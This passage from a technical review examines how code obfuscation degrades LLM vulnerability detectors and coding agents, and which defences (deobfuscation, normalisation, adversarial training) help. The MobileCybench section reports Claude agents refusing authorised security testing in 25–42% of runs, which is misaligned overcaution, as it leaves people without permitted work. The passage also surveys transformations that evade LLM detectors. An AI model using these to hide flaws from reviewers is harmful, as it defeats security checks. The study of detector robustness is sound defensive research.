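Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-Codex. For each language, they chose the five files on which obfuscation had hurt the 15 models most and the five on which it had helped most. The agents generally found more flaws than the plain models, with or without obfuscation. Virtualisation and inline assembly hindered them most. Codex found the flaw in all five Solidity contracts on which obfuscation had hurt the models most, but in only two of them after inline assembly was added.

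Li and colleagues say in one place that the agents were much more robust than the plain models and in another that obfuscation affected both almost equally. The comparison favours the agents because it uses the files on which those 15 models changed their answers most, and some of those changes were probably accidents that a different system wouldn't repeat. Each group also has only five files, so one changed answer moves a score by 20 points.

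After the loops in one Python file were replaced with recursive functions, DeepSeek-V3 still found the flaw when used on its own. Inside Copilot, the same model recognised that the code was obfuscated but didn't report the flaw.

### Four agents on whole JavaScript applications

Tian and colleagues tested newer models on a harder task. The agents received a complete application, averaging 152 files and 36,875 lines, and had to find its flaws without being told where to look. The most common known flaws were cross-site scripting (12 applications) and path traversal (8). The agents could run code but not search the web, and had up to 60 minutes for each audit.

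Codex, Claude Code and ZCode are general coding agents, while OpenAnt is built to find vulnerabilities. The table compares the original programs with versions obfuscated with JavaScript Obfuscator. Times and costs are totals for all 40 programs.

| Agent and model | Recall | Precision | Time (minutes) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.5% → 50.0% | 82.5% → 92.9% | 122 → 172 | $12 → $17 |
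| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% → 52.5% | 78.0% → 58.6% | 98 → 221 | $34 → $89 |
| ZCode, GLM-5.3 | 70.0% → 52.5% | 38.0% → 52.6% | 378 → 644 | $8 → $80 |
| OpenAnt, GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.5% → 47.5% | 52.0% → 43.4% | 247 → 224 | $117 → $214 |

Every agent found fewer flaws in the obfuscated code. Claude Code fell from 40 to 21 and OpenAnt from 35 to 19, losses of almost half. ZCode fell from 28 to 21, a loss of a quarter, and Codex from 25 to 20, a loss of a fifth. The agents' totals differed widely on the original code but were nearly equal on the obfuscated code. Perhaps about half of the flaws are easy enough to find in either form, but testing this would require knowing whether the four agents found the same ones.

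OpenAnt found ten more flaws than Codex in the original code but one fewer in the obfuscated code, at about 13 times the cost. Both used the same model, so the difference on the original code must come from the software around the model.

Precision here is the share of an agent's reports that two reviewers confirmed as real flaws, including flaws other than the 40 known ones. Obfuscation raised precision for Codex and ZCode but lowered it for Claude Code and OpenAnt, which also missed more flaws. Codex may have reported only what it could confirm in the obfuscated code, which would explain why it missed more flaws but raised fewer false alarms.

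Obfuscation also made the audits more expensive, from 37% more for Codex to about ten times as much for ZCode. But the audits started out cheap, and even the higher prices would hardly deter an attacker. The cost per known flaw found rose from $0.48 to $0.83 for Codex, from $0.86 to $4.25 for Claude Code, from $0.28 to $3.82 for ZCode and from $3.35 to $11.25 for OpenAnt.

### How much of the lost recall is evasion?

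An agent that tests its suspicions by running the program would fail to confirm the flaws in the three programs that the obfuscator broke, and could reasonably leave them out. Three flaws are 7.5 points of recall. If an agent had found all three before and missed them afterwards for this reason, its remaining losses would be:

| Agent | Flaws lost | Lost in programs whose exploit still works, at least |
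|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 19 | 16 |
| ZCode | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAnt | 16 | 13 |

This is the least favourable assumption, because an agent can also find a flaw by reading a program that doesn't start. Even so, Claude Code and OpenAnt clearly no longer found many flaws that were still exploitable. The evidence for Codex is much weaker. Even if it stopped finding five flaws and found no new ones, a standard test would put the probability of such an uneven result by chance at about 6%, before allowing for broken programs.

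Tian and colleagues ran each audit three times and report averages. All eight recall figures in the table correspond to whole numbers of flaws, which would be unlikely for averages of three runs, so Tian and colleagues may have rounded the results or used medians. They give no spread for JavaScript Obfuscator, but in the tests of their own method it was about one flaw for each agent.

Training data could also distort the comparison. A model that had read about a flaw in training might recognise the original code but not the obfuscated version, which would lower its recall even if obfuscation had not weakened its analysis. To reduce this risk, Tian and colleagues say they used only flaws made public after every tested model had been released.

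### How agents get through obfuscation

Codex's audit of the original ua-parser-js, a library that identifies a visitor's browser, shows how an agent works. The library matches a value from the request against a slow regular expression (a text pattern), so a long value can keep the server busy. Codex searched the source, found where the value enters and where it is matched, and checked whether anything limited the value's length. It then ran the code on a long input, saw that the match was slow, and reported the flaw.

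Obfuscation interferes with the first step. A search for `readFileSync` in the running example finds nothing once the name is encoded, so the agent has to read more code to locate the file access. But the agent can run the program's own decoder to undo the encoding. It can also send the program a request for `../config.json` and look at the response, which works even if the code is unreadable. A model that only reads text has to work out both the decoded name and the program's response by reasoning.

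Tian and colleagues found that agents could often decode the affected code and identify the flaw. They attribute this to the obfuscator's fixed patterns, which an agent can learn to recognise.

Decoding takes effort, though, and the agent may direct it at the wrong code. In whistle, a debugging tool with a file-reading flaw, Codex took many steps to decode about 170 obfuscated files. It then investigated unrelated code for authorisation and certificate export, and missed the flaw. In a version of whistle transformed differently, the path from the request to the file stayed short. Codex decoded the few relevant names and found that the program skips its restriction on file names under certain settings.

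The 60-minute limit probably explains few of the missed flaws. Claude Code averaged five and a half minutes per obfuscated program and ZCode about 16, so most audits must have ended well before the limit. The agents might find more flaws if they ran a second audit or were told to keep looking.

### Transformations designed to mislead models

JavaScript Obfuscator applies general techniques that predate these agents. Tian and colleagues also developed their own method to protect released software, which reduced the number of known flaws each agent found by 52.0% to 60.7%. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) report in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* that edits that keep a program's syntax valid could hide at least 87% of the flaws each of five language models had detected, but only 44% for a sixth, GPT-5-mini. Both results are closer to a worst case than to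 the effect of routine obfuscation.

### Obfuscated Android apps

An independent experiment found a smaller effect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, asked five coding agents to attack 13 open-source Android apps, either as a malicious app on the same phone or as a remote user with an ordinary account. The agents received an obfuscated app package, alone or with the source code, and had two hours per attempt to submit a working exploit. An automatic check then tested whether the exploit had violated one of the app's security rules, such as who may read a file.

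The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 cases (28.8%) with the package alone and 41 (32.8%) with the source code, counting a case as a success if either of two attempts worked. The relative difference was larger for distinct vulnerabilities, of which the agents found 12 with the package alone and 17 with the source code. They found seven only with the source code and two only without it.

| Agent and model | Package alone | With source code |
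|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |

An agent succeeds with any one exploit and may miss other flaws, so these figures don't measure recall. The task also gives obfuscation less chance to affect the results. The agents could run the app on a simulated phone and query its server, and many weak points, such as messages that an app accepts from other apps, are visible from outside the code. Since the apps are open source, the models may also have seen their code in training, which would make the source less useful to them.

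Refusals also affected the two Claude agents' results. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to continue in 25% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42%, although Zhang and colleagues had special access for security work. An agent that refuses the task gains nothing from having the source code, so the two agents' unchanged scores are weak evidence that obfuscation made no difference.

### Why do the two main experiments differ?

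It may seem odd that the newer and stronger systems lost so much more recall. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues, models without tools | Tian and colleagues, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | find the flaw in one file | audit a whole application |
| Average size | 35 to 256 lines, depending on language | 36,875 lines |
| Obfuscation | one technique or a related group, applied by GPT-4o | several techniques together, applied by JavaScript Obfuscator |
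| Flaws found in original code | 15% to 58%, average for each language | 62.5% to 100%, for each agent |
| Flaws found in obfuscated code | 13% to 56% | 47.5% to 52.5% |

The older models had much lower recall to begin with, so it could not fall as far. They also received the right file and didn't have to search for it. In a large application, an agent uses names and strings to decide which of 152 files to read, and obfuscation removes these clues from every file. I think this and the combination of several obfuscation techniques are the most likely reasons for the larger losses, but neither experiment tested them.

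The results therefore don't show whether newer models are more robust than older ones. A direct test would give the same agent the same JavaScript flaw, once in a single file and once in the full application, and apply each technique separately.

Such a test could also cover the milder transformations. Li and colleagues' renaming and reformatting come closest to uglifying, and neither changed R1's success rate by more than six points in any of the three languages shown. Neither experiment tested function inlining, and Tian and colleagues didn't test minification on its own. Minified code keeps its property names and strings, so an agent could still search for `readFileSync`. I expect minification to reduce the agent's recall much less than obfuscation does.

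## What makes a detector more robust to transformed code?

The most reliable remedy is to give the detector the original source instead of the transformed code. A team without the source can try to undo the transformation, train the detector on transformed examples, or change the detector's input. Each of these helps, but only against some transformations.

### Scanning the original source

A company that writes its own JavaScript can run the detector before the build step minifies the files, as Pagano and colleagues recommend, so the transformation can't affect recall. But a build tool can change what a program does, as JavaScript Obfuscator did to whistle, and a scan of the source would miss a flaw introduced that way.

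Source maps can help a team that has only the minified files. A source map is a file that many build tools can write next to their output, so that a browser's debugger can show the code as the programmer wrote it. Shortened, the map for the running example might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "app.min.js",
  "sources": ["app.js"],
  "sourcesContent": ["function getName(req) { return ..."],
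  "names": ["getName", "req", "query", "name"],
  "mappings": "..."
}
```

In a source map, the `mappings` entry links positions in the minified file to lines and columns in the original, and `names` lists original identifiers. The optional `sourcesContent` entry contains the full original text, which a team can pass to the detector. Without it, the map can restore many names but not the comments or any code that the minifier removed.

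Many companies keep source maps off their public websites because the maps reveal the source, and a vendor who obfuscates a product has the same reason to withhold them. An adversary could also supply a map or repository that doesn't match the delivered program, for example one in which `getName` cleans its input. A team can detect a mismatch by building the program from the supplied source and comparing the result with the delivered file. This check requires the full build configuration and a build that produces the same output every time.

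### Normalising layout and names

Normalisation converts differently written versions of a program into one standard form before the detector processes them. A formatter does this for layout, as long as the training code went through the same formatter.

Consistent renaming does the same for variables, with numbered placeholders like those in DeepWukong. After formatting and renaming, the original handler becomes:

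```js
function handler(VAR0, VAR1) {
  const VAR2 = getName(VAR0);
  if (!VAR2) {
    return VAR1.end();
  }
  const VAR3 = "data/" + VAR2;
  VAR1.end(fs.readFileSync(VAR3));
}
```

The uglified handler becomes:

```js
function handler(VAR0, VAR1) {
  const VAR2 = getName(VAR0);
  if (!VAR2) return VAR1.end();
  VAR1.end(fs.readFileSync("data/" + VAR2));
}
```

The two now differ only in a pair of braces and in the variable that the compressor removed. A team could remove most of these remaining differences by running the same minifier, with the same settings, on all its training code and all the code it scans. Minifying code a second time usually changes little, so original and already minified files should come out nearly the same. Files already minified with a different tool would match less closely.

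SySeVR's stability under renaming and the pre-tokenised LineVul's stability under reformatting both support normalisation against the changes it is designed for.

Normalisation also removes information the detector could use, because a variable name like `userInput` or `sanitizedPath` often describes the program accurately, and normalisation replaces it with something like `VAR2`. The effect of this loss is hard to measure, because accuracy can also drop when normalisation removes a shortcut that would have failed on other projects anyway. For example, pre-tokenising LineVul's input lowered its accuracy on Big-Vul but improved it on Chromium and Debian.

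Renaming variables also does nothing about encoded strings, opaque predicates or flattening. Undoing those takes a deobfuscator.

### Deobfuscation tools

JSIMPLIFIER, a JavaScript deobfuscator by Zhou and colleagues, works in three stages. The first repairs broken syntax and unpacks bundled files. The second simplifies the syntax tree and runs selected pieces of code in a sandbox. In the third, a language model gives the variables readable names.

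The tool handled all 20 obfuscation techniques in a test that applied each one to a short sample program. Zhou and colleagues also report 100% correctness, but this means only that the output was valid JavaScript. They judged whether the tool preserved behaviour by comparing control-flow and data-dependence graphs and reviewing programs by hand, and found that it did for 83 out of 100 programs. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%.

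The other 17 programs had problems such as missing branches, undefined variables and function calls in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues trace most of these failures to the language model's renaming. A detection pipeline doesn't need readable names, so it could skip the renaming stage and use placeholders. The first two stages alone handled 19 of the 20 techniques and took about 9 seconds per file instead of 87. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the output of these two stages preserves behaviour, but the rate should be higher than 83% if renaming is the main cause of failure.

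The tool simplified real files far less than benchmark programs. It cut Halstead length by 5.7% on 1,000 malicious scripts, compared with 88% on the benchmark of combined obfuscations. The benchmark programs average only 8 kB, so the decoder an obfuscator adds may make up most of the file, and removing it greatly shortens the program. The same decoder would be a small part of a large script.

### Language models as deobfuscators

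Running a program's tests is a stricter check of behaviour than comparing graphs. Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) used this check in *JSDEOBSBENCH*. They obfuscated 1,298 solutions to programming puzzles with JavaScript Obfuscator, asked six language models to undo the obfuscation, and ran the results on each puzzle's test cases. They also tested two conventional tools, JS-deobfuscator and Synchrony. The table gives averages over seven transformations, applied one at a time.

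| Deobfuscator | Programs that pass all tests afterwards | Reduction in Halstead length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 38% |
| Codestral | 84% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64% | 27% |
| CodeLlama | 60% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 20% |
| Mixtral | 30% | 25% |
| JS-deobfuscator | 84% | 2% |
| Synchrony | 84% | 22% |

The two columns should be read together because a tool that returned the obfuscated program unchanged would pass every test. JS-deobfuscator left programs nearly unchanged. GPT-4o simplified the programs most and broke the fewest.

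All six models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The task was also easy in some respects, since each puzzle solution is short and does one thing. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on malicious scripts, comparing recorded behaviour instead of test results, the models preserved the scripts' behaviour in only 15% of cases on average. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o refusing the task, and many of the scripts were already obfuscated.

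String obfuscation was hardest for the models. Afterwards, 47% of programs still worked, compared with 79% for whitespace removal. In one failure, the original program joined three inputs in the order third, first, second. The model misread the encoded positions and produced clean, readable code that incorrectly joined them in the order second, first, third.

Combining transformations made the task much harder. With six at once, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 20%, and the other models averaged 2%. The two conventional tools also failed almost completely, but perhaps just because they couldn't handle the self-defending option, which only 2 of 1,298 programs survived. They handled nearly everything else. Self-defending is only one of the seven single transformations, but it appears in six of the seven possible sets of six, so the tools' scores would drop sharply even if combining the other transformations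 caused no trouble.

A simplified program that fails its tests can still be useful to a vulnerability detector. If self-defending code hangs after reformatting, a detector that only reads the program can still find a path traversal flaw in it. An agent that runs the program to confirm the flaw can't use the reformatted copy for that, but it could read that copy and test the obfuscated one.

The opposite case, in which a deobfuscated program passes ordinary tests but no longer contains the flaw, is more worrying. A language model asked for a clean version of our handler might add the missing check for `../` because it was trained on many handlers that have one. Tests that request ordinary file names would all pass, and the detector would correctly classify the new version as safe, but the delivered program would still be vulnerable. Neither of these experiments checked whether vulnerabilities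 survived deobfuscation or whether a detector found more of them afterwards.

### Augmentation and adversarial training

A team can also leave the code as it is and teach the detector to expect transformations. The simplest method is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training functions with their original labels. Let $f_\theta$ be a detector with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ a training function with label $y_i$, $T$ a set of transformations that includes leaving the code unchanged, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Augmentation minimises the average loss over all versions:

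$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each function:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{t \in T} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Suppose a detector gives a vulnerable function a probability of 0.9 in its original form, 0.8 after uglifying and 0.2 after flattening. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so the three losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.61. Augmentation uses their average, 0.65, while adversarial training uses the largest, 1.61, and so concentrates on the flattened version. Adversarial training should therefore protect better against someone who picks the most damaging rewrite, but it covers only the transformations in $T$.

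### ZigZag

An early attempt to go beyond augmentation came from Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*. Their method, ZigZag, splits a detector into a feature generator, which turns code into numbers, and two classifiers that judge those numbers separately. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the feature generator and both classifiers on the original functions.
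2. Keep the feature generator fixed. Train the classifiers to stay right on the originals while disagreeing as much as possible on the hard examples, meaning transformed functions that at least one of them gets wrong.
3. Keep the classifiers fixed. Train the feature generator so that the two classifiers agree on transformed functions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If $c_1(x)$ and $c_2(x)$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give for "vulnerable", step 2 minimises

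$$L_c(X) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in X''}\,\big|c_1(x) - c_2(x)\big|,$$

where $L_c(X)$ is the ordinary classification loss on the original functions $X$, $X''$ is the set of hard examples and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Step 3 minimises the same difference, $|c_1(x) - c_2(x)|$, over all transformed functions.

Suppose the two classifiers give a transformed vulnerable function probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Step 2 pushes these numbers further apart, which exposes features that leave room for disagreement. Step 3 changes the features until the numbers match. Step 3 doesn't use the function's label, so a match at 0.2 would satisfy it just as well as a match at 0.8. The method relies on the features of transformed functions ending up close to those of the originals, on which both classifiers are usually right.

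Li, Tang and colleagues tested this on 6,803 C programs and eight transformations from Tigress, a tool that rewrites C code. One of the transformations splits a function in two. They trained with three of the eight and tested on the original programs together with all eight altered versions:

| Detector | Missed flaws, before → after ZigZag | False alarms on safe code, before → after ZigZag |
|---|---|---|
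| SySeVR (slices, tokens) | 68.1% → 19.2% | 19.9% → 8.4% |
| Convolutional network (functions, tokens) | 49.9% → 29.5% | 41.6% → 21.4% |
| LSTM (functions, tokens) | 46.3% → 22.7% | 38.7% → 17.8% |
| LSTM (functions, syntax trees) | 45.9% → 21.1% | 37.7% → 16.8% |

An LSTM is a network that reads its input one step at a time. The detectors in the last two rows are both LSTMs with different inputs, and using the syntax tree as input made almost no difference to robustness.

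Plain augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. Training SySeVR on the same transformed programs without ZigZag reduced the share of flaws it missed by 35.6 percentage points, compared with 48.9 points with ZigZag. Plain augmentation also took 4.7 hours instead of 11.5.

### Does training help against unseen transformations?

SySeVR with ZigZag missed 18% of flaws on average under the three transformations it had trained on and 21% under the other five. This seems to contradict Risse, who found in 2023 that training on some transformations didn't help against others.

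The shared tool probably explains much of the difference. In the published example of a split function, Tigress also turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, replaced arrays with pointers, and wrote out named constants as numbers. Splitting a function requires none of these changes. If Tigress makes similar changes whichever transformation a user selects, the detector had already been trained on them, and the five "unseen" transformations were only partly new. Such shared changes would also explain why the original SySeVR did badly on all eight transformations, missing between 66% and 79% of flaws.

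Ren and colleagues' results on malicious scripts fit this explanation, since training on one obfuscator's output helped with that obfuscator but hardly at all with another. A good result on a new transformation from a familiar tool is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle code from an unfamiliar tool.

Li, Tang and colleagues also deliberately excluded obfuscation, arguing that users may refuse obfuscated code from a source they don't trust. So their results don't cover techniques such as encoded strings or virtualisation.

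An adversary who can try several transformed versions of the code may also evade a detector that does well on average, because only one version has to work. In three open-source products, FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL, the original SySeVR missed 19 known flaws after at least one of the transformations. The ZigZag version caught all 19 in at least one transformed version, but missed 12 of them in another.

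### Contrastive learning and Coca

Contrastive learning trains a detector's internal representation directly. It pulls the vectors of a function and its transformed copy together and pushes the vectors of other functions away. Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, applied it to three graph-based detectors, Devign, ReVeal and DeepWukong. The first part of their loss is, for one function $i$,

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)} / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

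Here $z_i$ is the function's vector, $z_{j(i)}$ is the vector of its transformed copy, and the sum covers every other vector $z_a$ in the current batch, including the copy's. The product $z_i \cdot z_a$ measures how similar two vectors are. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

In a batch with only the function, its copy and one unrelated function, a similarity of 0.9 to the copy and 0.5 to the unrelated function gives a fraction of 0.997 and a loss close to zero. If renaming lowers the similarity to the copy to 0.5, while the similarity to the unrelated function is 0.6, the fraction falls to 0.19 and the loss rises to 1.64. Training then changes the weights to move the copy closer to the function again.

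This part uses no labels, so a detector could satisfy it without learning anything about vulnerabilities. Cao and colleagues therefore add a supervised part, which has the same form but treats all functions with the same label as copies of each other. The total is a weighted sum,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{sup}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

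The training and test data came from five merged datasets and contained 335,671 C and C++ functions. The copies came from six transformations, including renaming, swapping independent statements and exchanging `for` and `while` loops.

| Detector | F1, ordinary training | F1, first part only | F1, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 32.0 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| ReVeal | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| DeepWukong | 27.2 | 21.9 | 32.3 |

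Training to match transformed copies without labels made all three detectors perform worse than ordinary training did. The gain appeared only after Cao and colleagues added the supervised part. They don't report a version trained with the supervised part alone, so the labels may be responsible for much of the gain.

The more basic limit is that these scores are for ordinary test functions. Cao and colleagues say the method makes detectors more robust, but they didn't test detection on transformed code, so the results show better accuracy but not whether robustness improved. The six transformations also exclude whitespace removal, inlining, string encoding and flattening.

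The supervised part could even strengthen a shortcut. If most vulnerable functions in a dataset come from a few projects with a recognisable style, pulling them together rewards the detector for recognising that style. The transformed copies counteract this only where a transformation changes that style.

### Giving a language model slices

*LLMxCPG* gives its detector a slice of the code rather than all of it. One language model writes a Joern query that extracts the slice, and a second classifies the slice as vulnerable or safe. Joern finds a path from a source to a sink, collects the variables used on the lines of that path, and then adds every statement that influences the path or those variables. In one example, this reduced an 85-line function to 18 lines. Across whole test sets, it removed between 68% and 91% of the code.

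Slicing should help against added code. If an obfuscator inserts calculations unconnected to the path, Joern leaves them out, so the second model never receives them. An opaque predicate is harder to exclude if it appears to control a statement on the path. Slicing also leaves names unchanged, since the slice is ordinary source text.

The query is the weak point because Joern's queries usually identify a sink by its function name, such as `skb_put` in the Linux kernel. Encoding the name can therefore hide the sink, as it can in DeepWukong. To find it, the query model would have to understand the encoding and write a query that doesn't depend on the name.

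Most errors come from this stage even on ordinary code. Three security experts examined the queries behind 25 wrong classifications and found that only 28% had captured the right pattern, while 40% searched for a different type of flaw and 32% missed necessary context. A transformation that makes the code harder to read would probably add to these errors before the second model starts.

*LLMxCPG* claims robust detection under various changes to the code's syntax, although extracting code into a new function reduced recall. The starting scores, on unchanged code, affect how to interpret that claim:

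| Test set | Precision | Recall | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI (programs written by language models) | 81% | 81% | 0.547 |
| PrimeVul (real functions) | 100% | 45% | 0.594 |
| SVEN (real functions, project data unseen in training) | 56% | 95% | 0.334 |

The system reports a flaw if the second model's probability is above the threshold. On PrimeVul it found 18 of 40 flaws with no false alarms. On SVEN it found nearly all the flaws but also flagged about three quarters of the safe functions.

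The thresholds differ because the system's developers chose one for each dataset, using 20 labelled examples. This complicates any robustness test. Suppose a transformation raises every probability by 0.1, for vulnerable and safe code alike. On PrimeVul, recall could rise and precision would probably fall, even though the model separates the two classes as well as before. The transformation would look helpful if a report gave only recall and harmful if it gave only precision. Someone scanning an unfamiliar obfuscated program also rarely has 20 labelled examples from the same obfuscator to use in choosing a new threshold.

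### A protocol for testing a detector

A fair test starts with vulnerable programs that have a working exploit, a test suite and a repaired version. The repaired version is the best available safe example because it shares the vulnerable program's author, style and length. The test can then proceed like this:

1. **Fix the detector first.** Choose its weights and threshold before looking at any transformed test code. Keep all versions of a program, including the repaired one, on the same side of the split between training and test data, and preferably keep whole projects together.
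2. **Apply each transformation alone, then in combination.** Record the tool, its version and its settings. Whitespace removal, inlining, uglifying and full obfuscation give 15 possible sets. With seven transformations there are 127, of which Chen and colleagues tested a random fifth.
3. **Check every program after transforming it.** The tests should still pass. The exploit should work on the vulnerable version and fail on the repaired one. Leave out a program that fails, and report how many did.
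4. **Send the unaltered code through the same steps.** If its score changes, the pipeline is at fault.
5. **Use at least one tool that contributed nothing to training.** Report its results separately from those for familiar tools.
6. **Count a program that the detector can't process as unreported.**
7. **Report vulnerable and safe code separately,** for the same programs before and after each transformation.

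Step 3 takes the most work if no exploit exists. Li, Tang and colleagues had experts confirm by hand that flaws survived in 200 transformed programs, which took about 105 hours, or half an hour per program. An automatic exploit makes the same check in seconds and can be rerun for every combination.

For step 7, a table of paired results is more informative than two recall figures. Suppose a test covers 200 vulnerable programs:

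| | Found after transformation | Missed after transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Found before | 120 | 40 |
| Missed before | 10 | 30 |

Recall falls from 80% to 65%, a drop of 15 points. The table also shows that the detector lost a quarter of the flaws it had found and gained ten that it had missed. Only the 50 programs on which the answer changed contribute to the drop. If $b$ is the number lost, $c$ the number gained and $n$ the total, the standard error of the drop is

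$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{50 - \frac{900}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. With 40 programs and the same proportions, it would run from 0 to 30, and the test could hardly distinguish a harmless transformation from a very damaging one.

The repaired versions allow a further check. A detector gets a pair right if it flags the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. A detector that flags all obfuscated code, or none of it, gets no pairs right.
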